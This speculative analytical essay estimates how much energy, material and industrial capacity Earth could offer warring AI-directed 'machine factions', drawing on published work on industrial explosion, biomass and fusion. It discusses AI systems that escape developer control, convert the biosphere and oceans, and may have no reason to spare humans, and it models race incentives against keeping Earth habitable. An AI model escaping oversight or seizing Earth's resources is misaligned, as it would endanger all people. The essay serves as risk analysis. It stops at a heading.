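# The military and industrial value of Earth's surface and biosphere to machine factions at war

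## What would a machine faction at war want from Earth?

The value of Earth to machines at war is a small, speculative topic within the study of advanced AI. The scenario is that AI systems come to run mines, factories, power plants and weapons with little or no human labour, and several of them fall into conflict. A machine faction is an AI system, or a group that AI systems direct, that controls its own industry and armed force and competes with others like it. None exists today, but one might grow out of a national army, a company's automated plants, or a set of AI systems that escaped their developers' control. Each faction would have to decide whether to build over Earth's land and sea, build in space, or do both in some order. Humans have a stake in that decision because they depend on the same land, air and water.

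Unlike any army in history, such factions could expand their industry without human workers. Today, however cheap machines become, a new factory still needs people to staff it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) treats this shortage of workers as the main limit on physical production. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, leaving little for expansion. An AI that could do any cognitive job could also operate robot arms, excavators and cranes, and factories can build more robots. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Output can then go into more mines, power plants and robots, so growth compounds.

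An automated industrial base's doubling time is how long it takes to build a second base of the same size. Binder estimates this at roughly a year with American production methods of 2017. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even if nobody automated research. Binder's estimate is for an economy at peace, though, and a faction under attack would have to use part of its output for weapons and repairs.

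### Power and energy

Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate at which energy flows, is measured in watts, or joules per second. Our World in Data's *A sense of units and scale for electrical energy production and consumption* (2017) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt plant, which delivers 24,000 megawatt-hours of energy if it runs at full power for a day. A faction at war can burn a stock of energy, such as an oil field, as fast as it can build furnaces, while a flow such as sunlight never runs out but arrives at a rate the faction cannot control.

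An LED bulb draws about 10 watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on 100, according to Wiblin and Shulman in a podcast interview about an automated economy. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (Mueller, 2021) gives as the average output of a typical reactor. The US Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024) equates a gigawatt with 100 million LED bulbs, or half a Hoover Dam. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, or the output of a thousand typical reactors. A petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts.

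World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is about 19 TW, or the output of 19,000 one-gigawatt reactors. It comes to some 2,400 watts per person, about two dozen times the power a human body uses.

### What Earth could supply

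A faction could draw five things from Earth: flows of energy, materials, working industry, cooling, and cover or position.

Energy flows come mostly from the Sun, directly as light and indirectly as wind, waves and falling water. A faction must use energy to make solar panels, and their energy payback time is how long they must run to produce that much energy. A power source with a long payback time is of little use to a faction that may lose the war before that time has passed.

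Earth's materials lie in the crust, the oceans and the biosphere (all living things and the matter and energy in them). Binder expects the crust to hold enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and expects only oil to run short.

Working industry may be the most distinctive of the five, since there is almost none elsewhere in the solar system. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay on economic dominance after advanced AI, puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A faction that moved to the Moon or an asteroid would leave nearly all of that behind and start again from a seed factory, a small automated plant that uses local material to build more industrial equipment.

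Cooling matters because nearly all the energy that machines use ends as heat, as Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* finds when it follows captured sunlight through batteries, plants and animals. On the ground, air and water carry this waste heat off. In a vacuum only radiation can, so an orbital data centre (one or more satellites running computers on solar power) needs radiators large enough to shed all of it. On the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* mentions the oceans as coolant that an AI could boil off.

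The planet as a whole is also in a vacuum, however, and can lose heat only by radiating it to space. This sets two limits on waste heat. At the habitability limit, the planet becomes too hot for humans and ecosystems to survive. The machine limit is higher, and is the point where machines can no longer stay cool. Between the two limits, a faction could keep expanding on a planet where people could not live.

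The value of cover and position is harder to quantify. Rock and deep water can hide machines and shield them from attack. A faction on the surface is also close to its rivals' factories, which makes it easier for each side to strike the other. To leave, a faction must climb out of Earth's gravity well, the energy barrier between the surface and space. Engineers express the difficulty of such a journey as delta-v, the total change in speed a spacecraft needs to make it.

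A faction could use small amounts of all five without changing the planet much. Conversion of Earth means turning land, sea, air or living matter into power supply, factories, computers or fuel on a scale that does change the planet. Solar farms today fall far short of that. Clamons estimates that they absorb about 1.2 TW of sunlight, roughly seven millionths of what reaches Earth. At the other extreme, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives boiling the oceans, taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, and dismantling the planet itself as examples of what industrial expansion might involve. Conversion does not require hostility to people. In those notes, most of the danger from expansion is a by-product that arises when AI systems hold all the power and have no reason to spare anyone. Whether they would have a reason is in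 dispute.

### Earth beside the Sun

From the Sun's direction Earth is a flat disc, and it catches only the light that falls on that disc. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) publishes standard values for the quantities involved. IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets sunlight at Earth's distance at 1,361 watts per square metre, Earth's equatorial radius at 6.378 × 10⁶ metres and the Sun's total output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. The power that reaches Earth is the area of the disc times the strength of the light:

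π × (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W, or 174 PW

Earth's share of the Sun's output follows:

1.74 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ 3.828 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. *The Solar Constant*, by Kennewell and McDonald, gives the same fraction as 0.000000045 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* also gives one part in 2.2 billion, but the percentage printed beside it is a hundred times too high.

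Not all of this light is available even in principle. Clouds and the surface reflect about 31 percent of it, according to BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*, and the planet absorbs the remaining 120 PW. The table compares these quantities with current human energy use. The ratios are calculated from the figures above, and the entry for human bodies assumes 8 billion people at 100 watts each.

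| Source or use of power | Power | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| One typical nuclear reactor | 1 GW | 1/19,000 |
| The bodies of 8 billion people | 0.8 TW | 1/24 |
| Human energy use, 2025 | 19 TW | 1 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 120 PW | about 6,300 times |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 174 PW | about 9,000 times |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 20 trillion times |

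Even a small part of Earth's sunlight would support an industry far larger than today's. Wiblin and Shulman consider harvesting 5 or 10 percent, which comes to more than a million watts for every person alive. If machines were at least as energy-efficient as biology, a million watts would run 50,000 artificial equivalents of a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. That assumption is generous, but a faction whose machines were ten times less efficient would still command far more labour than any state in history.

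The rest of the Sun's light misses Earth. To catch much of it, a faction would need a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and then another 31 times to equal the Sun's output.

Every faction starts on Earth, with its factories, computers and enemies all there, and the first 13 of those 44 doublings could in principle take place without leaving. If a war is decided early, Earth will still be most of what any faction has. But Earth receives only a tiny share of the solar system's sunlight, so a faction planning for the distant future could disregard it. Earth's importance in a war therefore depends on how long the war lasts compared with the doubling time. A war of a few days would leave no time to build anything, so only existing machines would count. In a war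 lasting decades, industry in space might have time to overtake everything on the ground.

### Peacetime value and wartime value

Distinguishing Earth's peacetime value from its wartime value helps explain the puzzle. Its peacetime value is its share of the resources that a faction could use in the long run, while its wartime value is how much using it affects who wins. A resource can have almost no value by one measure and a lot by the other, much as a bridge may be worth little to a country's economy and still decide a campaign.

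Earth's peacetime value, measured by sunlight, is the 4.5 parts in 10 billion worked out above. Its share of the solar system's mass is larger. By the IAU's constants, Jupiter is about 318 times as heavy as Earth and the Sun about 333,000 times as heavy, so a faction short of matter rather than light would have more reason to want the planet. But nearly all of that matter lies beneath the surface and biosphere, so the faction would have to dig up the whole globe to get it.

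A machine faction that leaves Earth habitable may give up resources, time or some chance of victory. In peacetime, the largest loss is probably delay. Redwood Research guesses that keeping humans alive would slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and that preserving Earth as well would take more, but still probably less than a billionth of long-run resources. It calls the notes containing these guesses low-effort and very speculative. It also makes an exception for AI systems that compete in an industrial race and cannot coordinate.

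A short calculation shows why the exception matters. Take two factions of equal size, each doubling its industry once a year, and let one of them accept a delay in order to spare Earth. If its delay is *t* and the doubling time is *T*, its share of their combined industry falls from one half to

1 ÷ (1 + 2^(*t*/*T*))

A two-year delay leaves the slower faction with 20 percent of the two factions' combined production, since, as Binder observes, a two-year head start means four times the production. A one-month delay leaves it with 48.6 percent. Forethought, writing about countries rather than machine factions, describes how a temporary lead on Earth could become a lasting lead in the solar system if each party claims resources in space in proportion to its economy. The slower faction would then lose 1.4 percent of the solar system's resources because of a one-month delay, a share about 30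 million times Earth's share of the Sun's light.

This figure illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. It assumes steady growth, a peaceful division of space and no fighting. Fighting could make the loss much worse, since a faction with a small lead in production might use that lead to destroy its rival and take all of space. Forethought leaves open whether the race for space would reward the leader more than in proportion to its lead. The loss could also disappear if both factions accepted the same month's delay, because it comes entirely from falling behind a rival.

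## How much energy and material do Earth's living things, oceans and crust hold?

Besides the flow of sunlight, Earth holds stocks of fuel and raw material that machines could cut, dig or pump. What a faction gives up by sparing Earth depends partly on the size of these stocks. A convenient yardstick is a day of sunlight, meaning all the light that reaches the planet in 24 hours:

1.74 × 10¹⁷ W × 86,400 s ≈ 1.5 × 10²² J

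At its present rate, humanity takes about 25 years to use that much energy.

### Living matter as fuel

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would consume the biosphere because living things contain usable energy. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day, but warns that he has not done the calculation for years.

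Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, provide the census needed to check him. They estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Life on land accounts for 470 billion, life in the sea for only 6 billion, and microbes deep underground and beneath the sea floor for most of the rest. Doubling the carbon gives the dry weight. Wood holds about 19 megajoules per kilogram, according to Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. If all dry biomass burns like wood, the 1.48 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land carry on average

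4.7 × 10¹⁴ kg × 2 × 1.9 × 10⁷ J/kg ÷ 1.48 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ J/m²

Clouds and air block part of the sunlight. *The energy balance over land and sea*, which combines ground measurements with 43 climate models, gives an average of 185 watts per square metre at the land surface, or 1.6 × 10⁷ joules per square metre per day. Burning the life on an average square metre of land would therefore release about as much energy as sunlight delivers there in 7.5 days. Plants make up nearly all of the land total, and the census estimate for them is uncertain by a factor of 1.2, so the figure is probably between six and nine days. Soares's figure of ten is a little high for land as a whole and too low for dense forest. Freitas also gets ten to one, but he counts only visible light over an eight-hour day.

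For the whole planet the ratio is much lower, because the sea holds so little life at any moment. The 550 billion tonnes of carbon in Earth's living things store 2.1 × 10²² joules, equal to 1.4 days of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, or 2.6 days of what reaches the surface. Marine life accounts for about 22 minutes of the 1.4 days. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) gives a total of 1.9 × 10²² joules, using a slightly different conversion.

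A faction could not collect all of this. By the census, only about 320 billion tonnes of the carbon are above ground, and the rest is in roots, soil and deep rock. Freitas puts living matter at about 23 percent carbon by weight, which implies that a little over half of fresh biomass is water. Boiling off that water takes about 3 megajoules per kilogram of dry fuel, a sixth of the fuel's energy, although sun and wind would do some of the drying. Transport takes less energy than drying: if a lorry uses 1 to 2 megajoules to move a tonne one kilometre, a 100-kilometre haul uses 1 or 2 percent of the energy in the load. Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would use only 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the air, even though he assumes twice as much living carbon as the census found.

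After these deductions, about 1.0 × 10²² joules remain, which is as much energy as sunlight delivers to Earth in two-thirds of a day. Biomass therefore still contains more energy than it takes to collect, which is the test Soares considers decisive. He points out that an AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it need not choose between them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the energy in the biosphere is "a rounding error" compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

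In a war, how fast a faction could harvest plants would matter more than the total it could harvest. The plants above ground weigh about 1.4 trillion tonnes when fresh. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of human industry moves somewhat over a million kilograms of material per second. At a million kilograms per second, the harvest would take 44 years and deliver an average of 7 TW, well under half of what humanity uses now. To burn the biosphere in a single year, a faction would need dozens of times more machinery than everything that digs, cuts and hauls today. A faction with a smaller fleet could still use wood as a local or emergency fuel.

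### Photosynthesis

Plants also provide a flow of energy as they regrow. Schramski and colleagues estimate yearly growth at 2 × 10²¹ joules, which averages 63 TW, while Freitas uses 140 TW for the energy that goes into photosynthesis. Both figures are several times human energy use but less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. According to *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, from Encyclopédie de l'environnement, the sea contributes almost as much of this growth as the land because plankton live and die so quickly. Natural energy flows that do not come from sunlight are small. Halloy and colleagues put heat from Earth's interior at roughly 10 TW and the tides at roughly 1 TW.

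Plants are poor solar collectors. A square metre of vegetation stores energy at about half a watt, based on Freitas's figure for average growth on land. A solar panel of 20 percent efficiency on the same ground would deliver 37 watts, some 70 times as much. In about 13 days, the panel would produce as much electricity as a power station could by burning all the plants on that square metre and converting a third of the heat. The ground under a forest is therefore worth far more to a machine faction than the trees, provided the faction has panels to put there.

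### Fossil carbon and uranium

Coal is the largest store of chemical fuel that people already know how to use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists coal resources of 5.8 × 10²³ joules, equal to 38 days of sunlight, against 4 days for oil and natural gas together. These totals include a great deal of fuel that nobody could extract at a profit today. Schramski and colleagues count only recoverable fuel and estimate less than 4 × 10²² joules for coal, oil and gas combined, or under 3 days. Automated mines that pay no wages might reach some of the difference, but only where a seam yields more energy than it takes to dig. Even the lower estimate could meet human energy use for up to 60 years, and mines, pipelines and power stations already exist to exploit it.

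The uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory would yield surprisingly little energy in today's reactors, equal to about nine hours of sunlight. These reactors leave most of the metal unused, and breeder reactors, which turn it into new fuel, would extract far more. Schramski and colleagues put recoverable nuclear energy at about 5 × 10²³ joules, or 33 days of sunlight. *Up-down asymmetric tokamaks* (2016), a work on fusion reactor design, goes much further and rates uranium and thorium in breeders as a rival to fusion fuel. That can be true only if one counts metal scattered thinly through ordinary rock, which a faction in a hurry would not mine.

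### Fusion fuel

If fusion works, the deuterium in seawater overturns this ranking. Every tonne of seawater contains about 35 grams of this heavy form of hydrogen. Catling, Krissansen-Totton and Robinson (2024) calculate in *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* that fusing deuterium with itself releases 3.5 × 10¹¹ joules per gram. An ocean of 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms would therefore yield about 1.75 × 10³¹ joules, as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in 3.2 million years. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate is about a tenth lower. *Up-down asymmetric tokamaks* gives only about 10³⁰ joules, which is still about 180,000 years of sunlight.

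Engineers are starting with an easier reaction, which fuses deuterium with tritium, a still heavier and radioactive form of hydrogen. It ignites at about 50 million degrees, while deuterium alone needs 400 million. Tritium decays within decades, so a reactor has to breed it from lithium, and the lithium supply limits how much energy the reaction can provide. By Catling and colleagues' figures, the lithium in known ores would last 60 years at a power of 1,000 TW, and the lithium dissolved in the sea would last 160,000 years.

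| Stock | Energy (joules) | In sunlight on Earth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in today's reactors | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 9 hours | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| All living matter | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.4 days | Calculated from Bar-On and colleagues |
| Recoverable fossil fuel | under 4 × 10²² | under 3 days | Schramski and colleagues |
| Oil and gas, all resources | 6.1 × 10²² | 4 days | Nachtrieb and Smith |
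| Recoverable nuclear fuel | 5 × 10²³ | 33 days | Schramski and colleagues |
| Coal, all resources | 5.8 × 10²³ | 38 days | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion, lithium from ores | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | Calculated from Catling and colleagues |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion, lithium from the sea | 5 × 10²⁷ | 900 years | Calculated from Catling and colleagues |
| Deuterium–deuterium fusion | 1.75 × 10³¹ | 3.2 million years | Calculated from Catling and colleagues |

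The deuterium in the sea holds more than 800 million times the energy of everything alive. Fusing the deuterium in a tonne of seawater would release as much energy as burning 650 tonnes of dry wood. A faction with working fusion plants would have little reason to burn forests, and it could take its fuel from the sea without noticeably changing it. However, Catling and colleagues estimate that waste heat from fusion plants running at 10 PW would eventually warm the planet by about 15 °C, so Earth would become uninhabitable long before fuel ran short.

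Counting the ocean's fusion fuel does little to change how Earth compares with space as an energy source. The Sun radiates as much energy in under 13 hours as all the ocean's deuterium contains. Deuterium could still provide local energy, at night and under cloud, to a faction that has not yet left Earth. But the faction would have to build the reactors first, so fusion is a doubtful asset in a war that begins before they exist.

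### Ores, water, carbon and nitrogen

Earth's crust is valuable mainly because natural processes have already concentrated useful materials in parts of it. In an example from Halloy and colleagues, a mine working ore that is 1 percent copper has to dig and crush 100 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of metal. Average crust contains only about 60 parts per million of copper, so without ore the same kilogram would take roughly 17 tonnes of rock. Hot water moving through cracks over millions of years did much of this concentrating. The Moon has had no comparable circulation of water, and its rocks probably contain far fewer such deposits.

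Earth has lost some of its advantage. According to Schramski and colleagues, people have already mined most of the richest deposits of copper, iron, zinc, gold and silver. But the metal is still on the planet, much of it in buildings, cables and scrap heaps that are richer than any ore. Modern industry uses up to 80 of the 92 natural elements, according to Halloy and colleagues, and only Earth has working mines and refineries for all of them. Having these mines doesn't mean they could supply enough metal for a vast expansion of solar power.

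Earth differs most from the Moon in its supply of light elements. Halloy and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere holds around 10¹⁸ kilograms of nitrogen, which explosives and many industrial chemicals depend on. A faction anywhere on the surface can get it by compressing air. Lunar soil has plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but only traces of nitrogen and carbon, and the Moon's known water is mostly ice in dark craters near the poles. On Earth, a factory can draw water from a river or the sea for chemistry and cooling.

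Some bodies in space match or exceed Earth in particular materials. Some asteroids contain water-bearing minerals and a few percent carbon, others are largely iron and nickel that need no smelting, and the icy moons of the outer planets have more water than Earth does. But these materials are scattered over great distances, and a seed factory would have to find and refine them with the equipment it had brought. Solar collectors built mostly of silicon, aluminium and iron would be well suited to production on the Moon. Advanced chips would be much harder to make there because they need many rare elements and extreme purity. Earth's lead in materials is therefore greatest at the start of a war and shrinks as industry in space adapts to the materials it has.

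Living matter adds little to the stock of materials. Freitas lists about 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon in carbonate rock, some 18,000 times what the census finds in all living things. Biomass is 23 percent carbon, compared with 0.03 percent for average rock, but coal is richer still and lies in thick seams. The atoms in plants and animals would therefore have little value to a faction that uses ordinary mines and factories.

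### Replicators that eat the biosphere

That judgement could change if machines could feed on living things directly. Freitas analysed this possibility, which he called global ecophagy. Microscopic robots would digest biomass and turn its carbon into copies of themselves. Nobody has built such a replicator, but it would remove the need for harvesters, lorries and decades of hauling.

Freitas estimates that the simplest replicator would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. Without other limits, a single replicator would multiply through the whole biosphere in 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. But replicators that drift on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, or six hours if released at 10,000 sites. Some of his designs also use a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things, and this shortage could slow copying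 as much as 41-fold.

Heat is the tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules. Growth stops being exponential once the replicators release heat as fast as the planet can shed it at a given temperature. For an average of 27 °C, that happens when they have converted only 0.001 percent of the biomass. The remaining 17 doublings then take about seven months. If the replicators keep warming to 4 °C, Freitas's threshold for immediate detection, the process takes about 20 months. A faction willing to let the surface approach the boiling point of water could finish the last doubling in about 12 days.

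The 20-month figure looks too long, however. In Freitas's formula, a planet 4 °C warmer sheds about 10 PW of extra heat, or 5 × 10²³ joules over 20 months. Replicators that live on biomass alone cannot give off more heat than the biomass contains, which Freitas puts at about 10²³ joules and the census lowers to 2.1 × 10²². At 10 PW, they would exhaust that smaller amount in about 24 days. Freitas's formula also leaves out greenhouse feedbacks, which lengthen the estimate. With the climate sensitivity that Catling and colleagues use, holding the eventual warming to 4 °C would stretch the process to about three months. Freitas's main result survives both corrections, since heat still slows the process from hours to weeks or months.

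Peter McCluskey objected that replicators need not finish digesting what they attack. They could convert a tenth of the local biomass, store the rest for later and spread perhaps ten times faster than the heat limit suggests. He is right about the damage, because people depend on living plants and would be harmed even if the machines never burned the remains. But shredded biomass gives a faction no energy until something oxidises it, and the heat limit applies to that step. The limit is therefore a better guide to how fast a faction could gain energy from the biosphere than to how fast it could destroy it.

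### Taking the planet apart

The largest stock of material is Earth itself, and to use all of it a faction would have to lift it out of its own gravity. For a sphere of uniform density the energy required is

3*GM*² ÷ 5*R* ≈ 2.2 × 10³² J

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* Earth's mass and *R* its radius. Earth is denser towards the centre, which raises the true figure slightly. This is about 41 million years of sunlight on Earth. All the deuterium in the oceans, used with perfect efficiency, would cover 8 percent of it. Removing just the outermost kilometre of rock would take nearly 16,000 years of sunlight.

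Taking the planet apart would require about a week of the Sun's total output. A faction could therefore do it only after building most of a Dyson swarm. A faction still fighting for control of Earth has nothing close to that, so the metal in the planet's core cannot influence an early war.

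## How fast could machine industry grow on Earth, and where would it stop?

How fast a faction's industry grows on the ground determines how much of Earth it could use before a war ends. Automated industry grows by copying itself. Power stations run smelters, smelters supply machine shops, and machine shops make parts for more of all three. This growth can continue until the industry runs out of land, materials or ways to stay cool.

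Payback times set the speed. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that it repays its energy in ten days. A faction that spends all this energy on more panels adds a tenth to its fleet each day, and the new panels help to make panels in turn:

doubling time = ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 × 10 days ≈ 7 days

Other industries work the same way, since it takes steel to build a steelworks and machine tools to make machine tools. A sector's payback time is how long new capacity must run to produce as much of the sector's product as was used to build it, including what suppliers used. The growth rate of the whole economy cannot exceed one divided by the longest payback time. If power stations have a payback time of one year, electricity limits a faction's growth even if it has unlimited steel and robots.

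### Growth with today's factories

In a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He began with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then assumed that robots and computers replaced every worker and that factories ran around the clock, and solved for the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. That rate is about 0.8 a year, or a doubling in ten and a half months. Removing the offices and other equipment that only human workers need raises it to 1.15 a year, or a doubling in about seven months.

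That economy still runs largely on fossil fuel. If it ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, its maximum growth rate would fall to 0.48 a year, which would double it in 17 months. The drop follows from Binder's payback times, converted here to days.

| Sector | Payback with current production | Payback if all-electric on today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
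| Electricity | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Maximum growth of the whole economy* | *1.15 a year* | *0.48 a year* |

Solar electricity alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy grows more slowly than any single payback time implies, because each industry must also supply all the others. For the same reason, free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, at which point machine tools and steel would become the constraint.

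A faction short of time would therefore have good reason to burn fossil fuel first and build solar farms later. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the remaining oil could build only about one more copy of today's capital stock, but that gas would not run short until the economy reached eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last even longer.

No existing economy has the right mix of industries for growth at these rates. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the changeover from today's US economy. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, but energy production grows more slowly. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay before new plant starts work, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Binder keeps human consumption at or above today's level, which a machine faction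 would not have to do. But reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up growth in his model, because the economy has too few factories that make machinery. Much of the surplus capital is housing, which is of little use for making machinery.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a single industry whose equipment produces *a* times its own value each year, and whose new factories take *L* years to open. Its growth rate *g* satisfies

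*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*)

With *a* = 2 and no delay, the industry doubles every four months. A half-year delay cuts *g* from 2 to 1.13, so doubling takes just over seven months. With the same delay, making the equipment twice as productive raises *g* only to 1.7. A faction that already grows quickly would therefore gain more from opening factories sooner than from designing better machines.

It would also grow faster with cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine built to last 30 years spends most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some old methods would suit it better than new ones. A 1947 steel mill employed more workers than a modern mill but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when labour costs almost nothing. Combining such changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, without any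 new technology.

War would also divert output from growth. In Binder's example, two countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces twice as much as the second. The arithmetic is the same if the half that isn't reinvested goes into missiles, so a faction that arms heavily at the start will have fewer factories to make weapons later.

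### Solar panels that repay themselves in days

Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they contain enough material to survive 25 years outdoors. A faction doubling every few weeks does not need panels that last that long. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last a single year, with every part as light as possible. The panel is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, and steel staples hold it to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

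Making a square metre of this film takes 4.08 megajoules. The cables that collect its current take another 0.51 and the equipment that raises the voltage 1.43, for a total of 6.02 megajoules. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts a quarter of that, and dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts. The payback time is

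6.02 × 10⁶ J ÷ 40 W ≈ 150,000 s ≈ 1.7 days

That system supplies power only by day and only at the site of the panels. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers, and it delivers that much energy in 10.4 days.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. Binder's example is an aluminium smelting cell, which takes 2.6 terajoules to build and each year produces metal that embodies 62 terajoules, so it has to run for about 16 days to match the energy that went into it. Normally that cost would hardly matter, because the cell would spread it over many years of production. In an industry that doubles every two weeks, however, most cells are only days or weeks old, and the cost per tonne of metal is much higher. Payback time therefore rises with the growth rate *g*, here measured per day:

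*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1, so *g* ≈ 0.054 per day

This gives a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 once Binder adds the time needed to process materials and build factories. Other versions of the system, with shorter lines or no batteries, double in 9 to 23 days. Even if materials wait twelve days at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

These are energy limits, and an actual economy could grow much more slowly. Nobody makes such panels on a large scale. One catalyst in the batteries has run for only hundreds of hours, although the design needs it to last a year. Binder also relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate the lightest workable plant for each of 36 processes. As a check, he repeated the calculation using the amount of equipment in today's factories and got a doubling time of 32 days. The exact doubling time is therefore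 uncertain, but the claim that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year looks fairly secure.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar starting speed with a different argument. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories would follow, and with today's physical technology the number of robots would double in roughly a year. Robots would then become cheaper to make as factories gained experience. Judging by other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. They use biology as a guide to the eventual limit, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

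One reader objected that the payback time of solar panels would limit self-copying factories to about one doubling a year. Another replied that physics allows faster growth, since duckweed lives on sunlight and doubles within days. Duckweed is weak evidence about an economy that needs wires, steel and batteries, but the engineering estimates in Binder's later design also support the reply.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

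Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and hard to analyse from physics alone. Chips are the most contested case. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a faction could offset long delays by expanding the chip industry early, though he had not investigated the question in detail.

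The worry has practical grounds. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Engineers also have to run real wafers through a new plant to find out why some chips fail, and better analysis cannot replace those trials. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will limit output over the next decade, but that shortage would ease if AI systems could do the work. A war could also destroy the few plants involved. A faction cut off from them could still make older, less powerful kinds of chip, and Binder's power equipment needs only ordinary silicon switches.

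Most economists do not expect an industrial explosion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the survey adds that economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which robots can perform every task in autonomous factories. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year to 2050, which would double the economy about every 20 years.

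Part of the gap comes from what each side measures. The economists forecast gross domestic product, the money value of what an economy makes, while Binder counts physical output, which could soar even as prices collapsed. The two sides also disagree about automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy whose tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back total output. When they freeze the set of automated tasks, productivity growth falls steeply, even though the machines doing those tasks keep improving.

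Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and sunlight on land would allow about eight. A faction that never automated its last few tasks could therefore become far stronger than any present state while using only a small part of the planet.

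Binder's calculations also assume full automation from the outset. Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection when he reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He said the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. He is right, and the economists' forecasts are evidence that it may not happen. Those forecasts are weaker evidence about how fast a faction would grow if it already ran its mines and factories without people.

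### Eight doublings to cover the land

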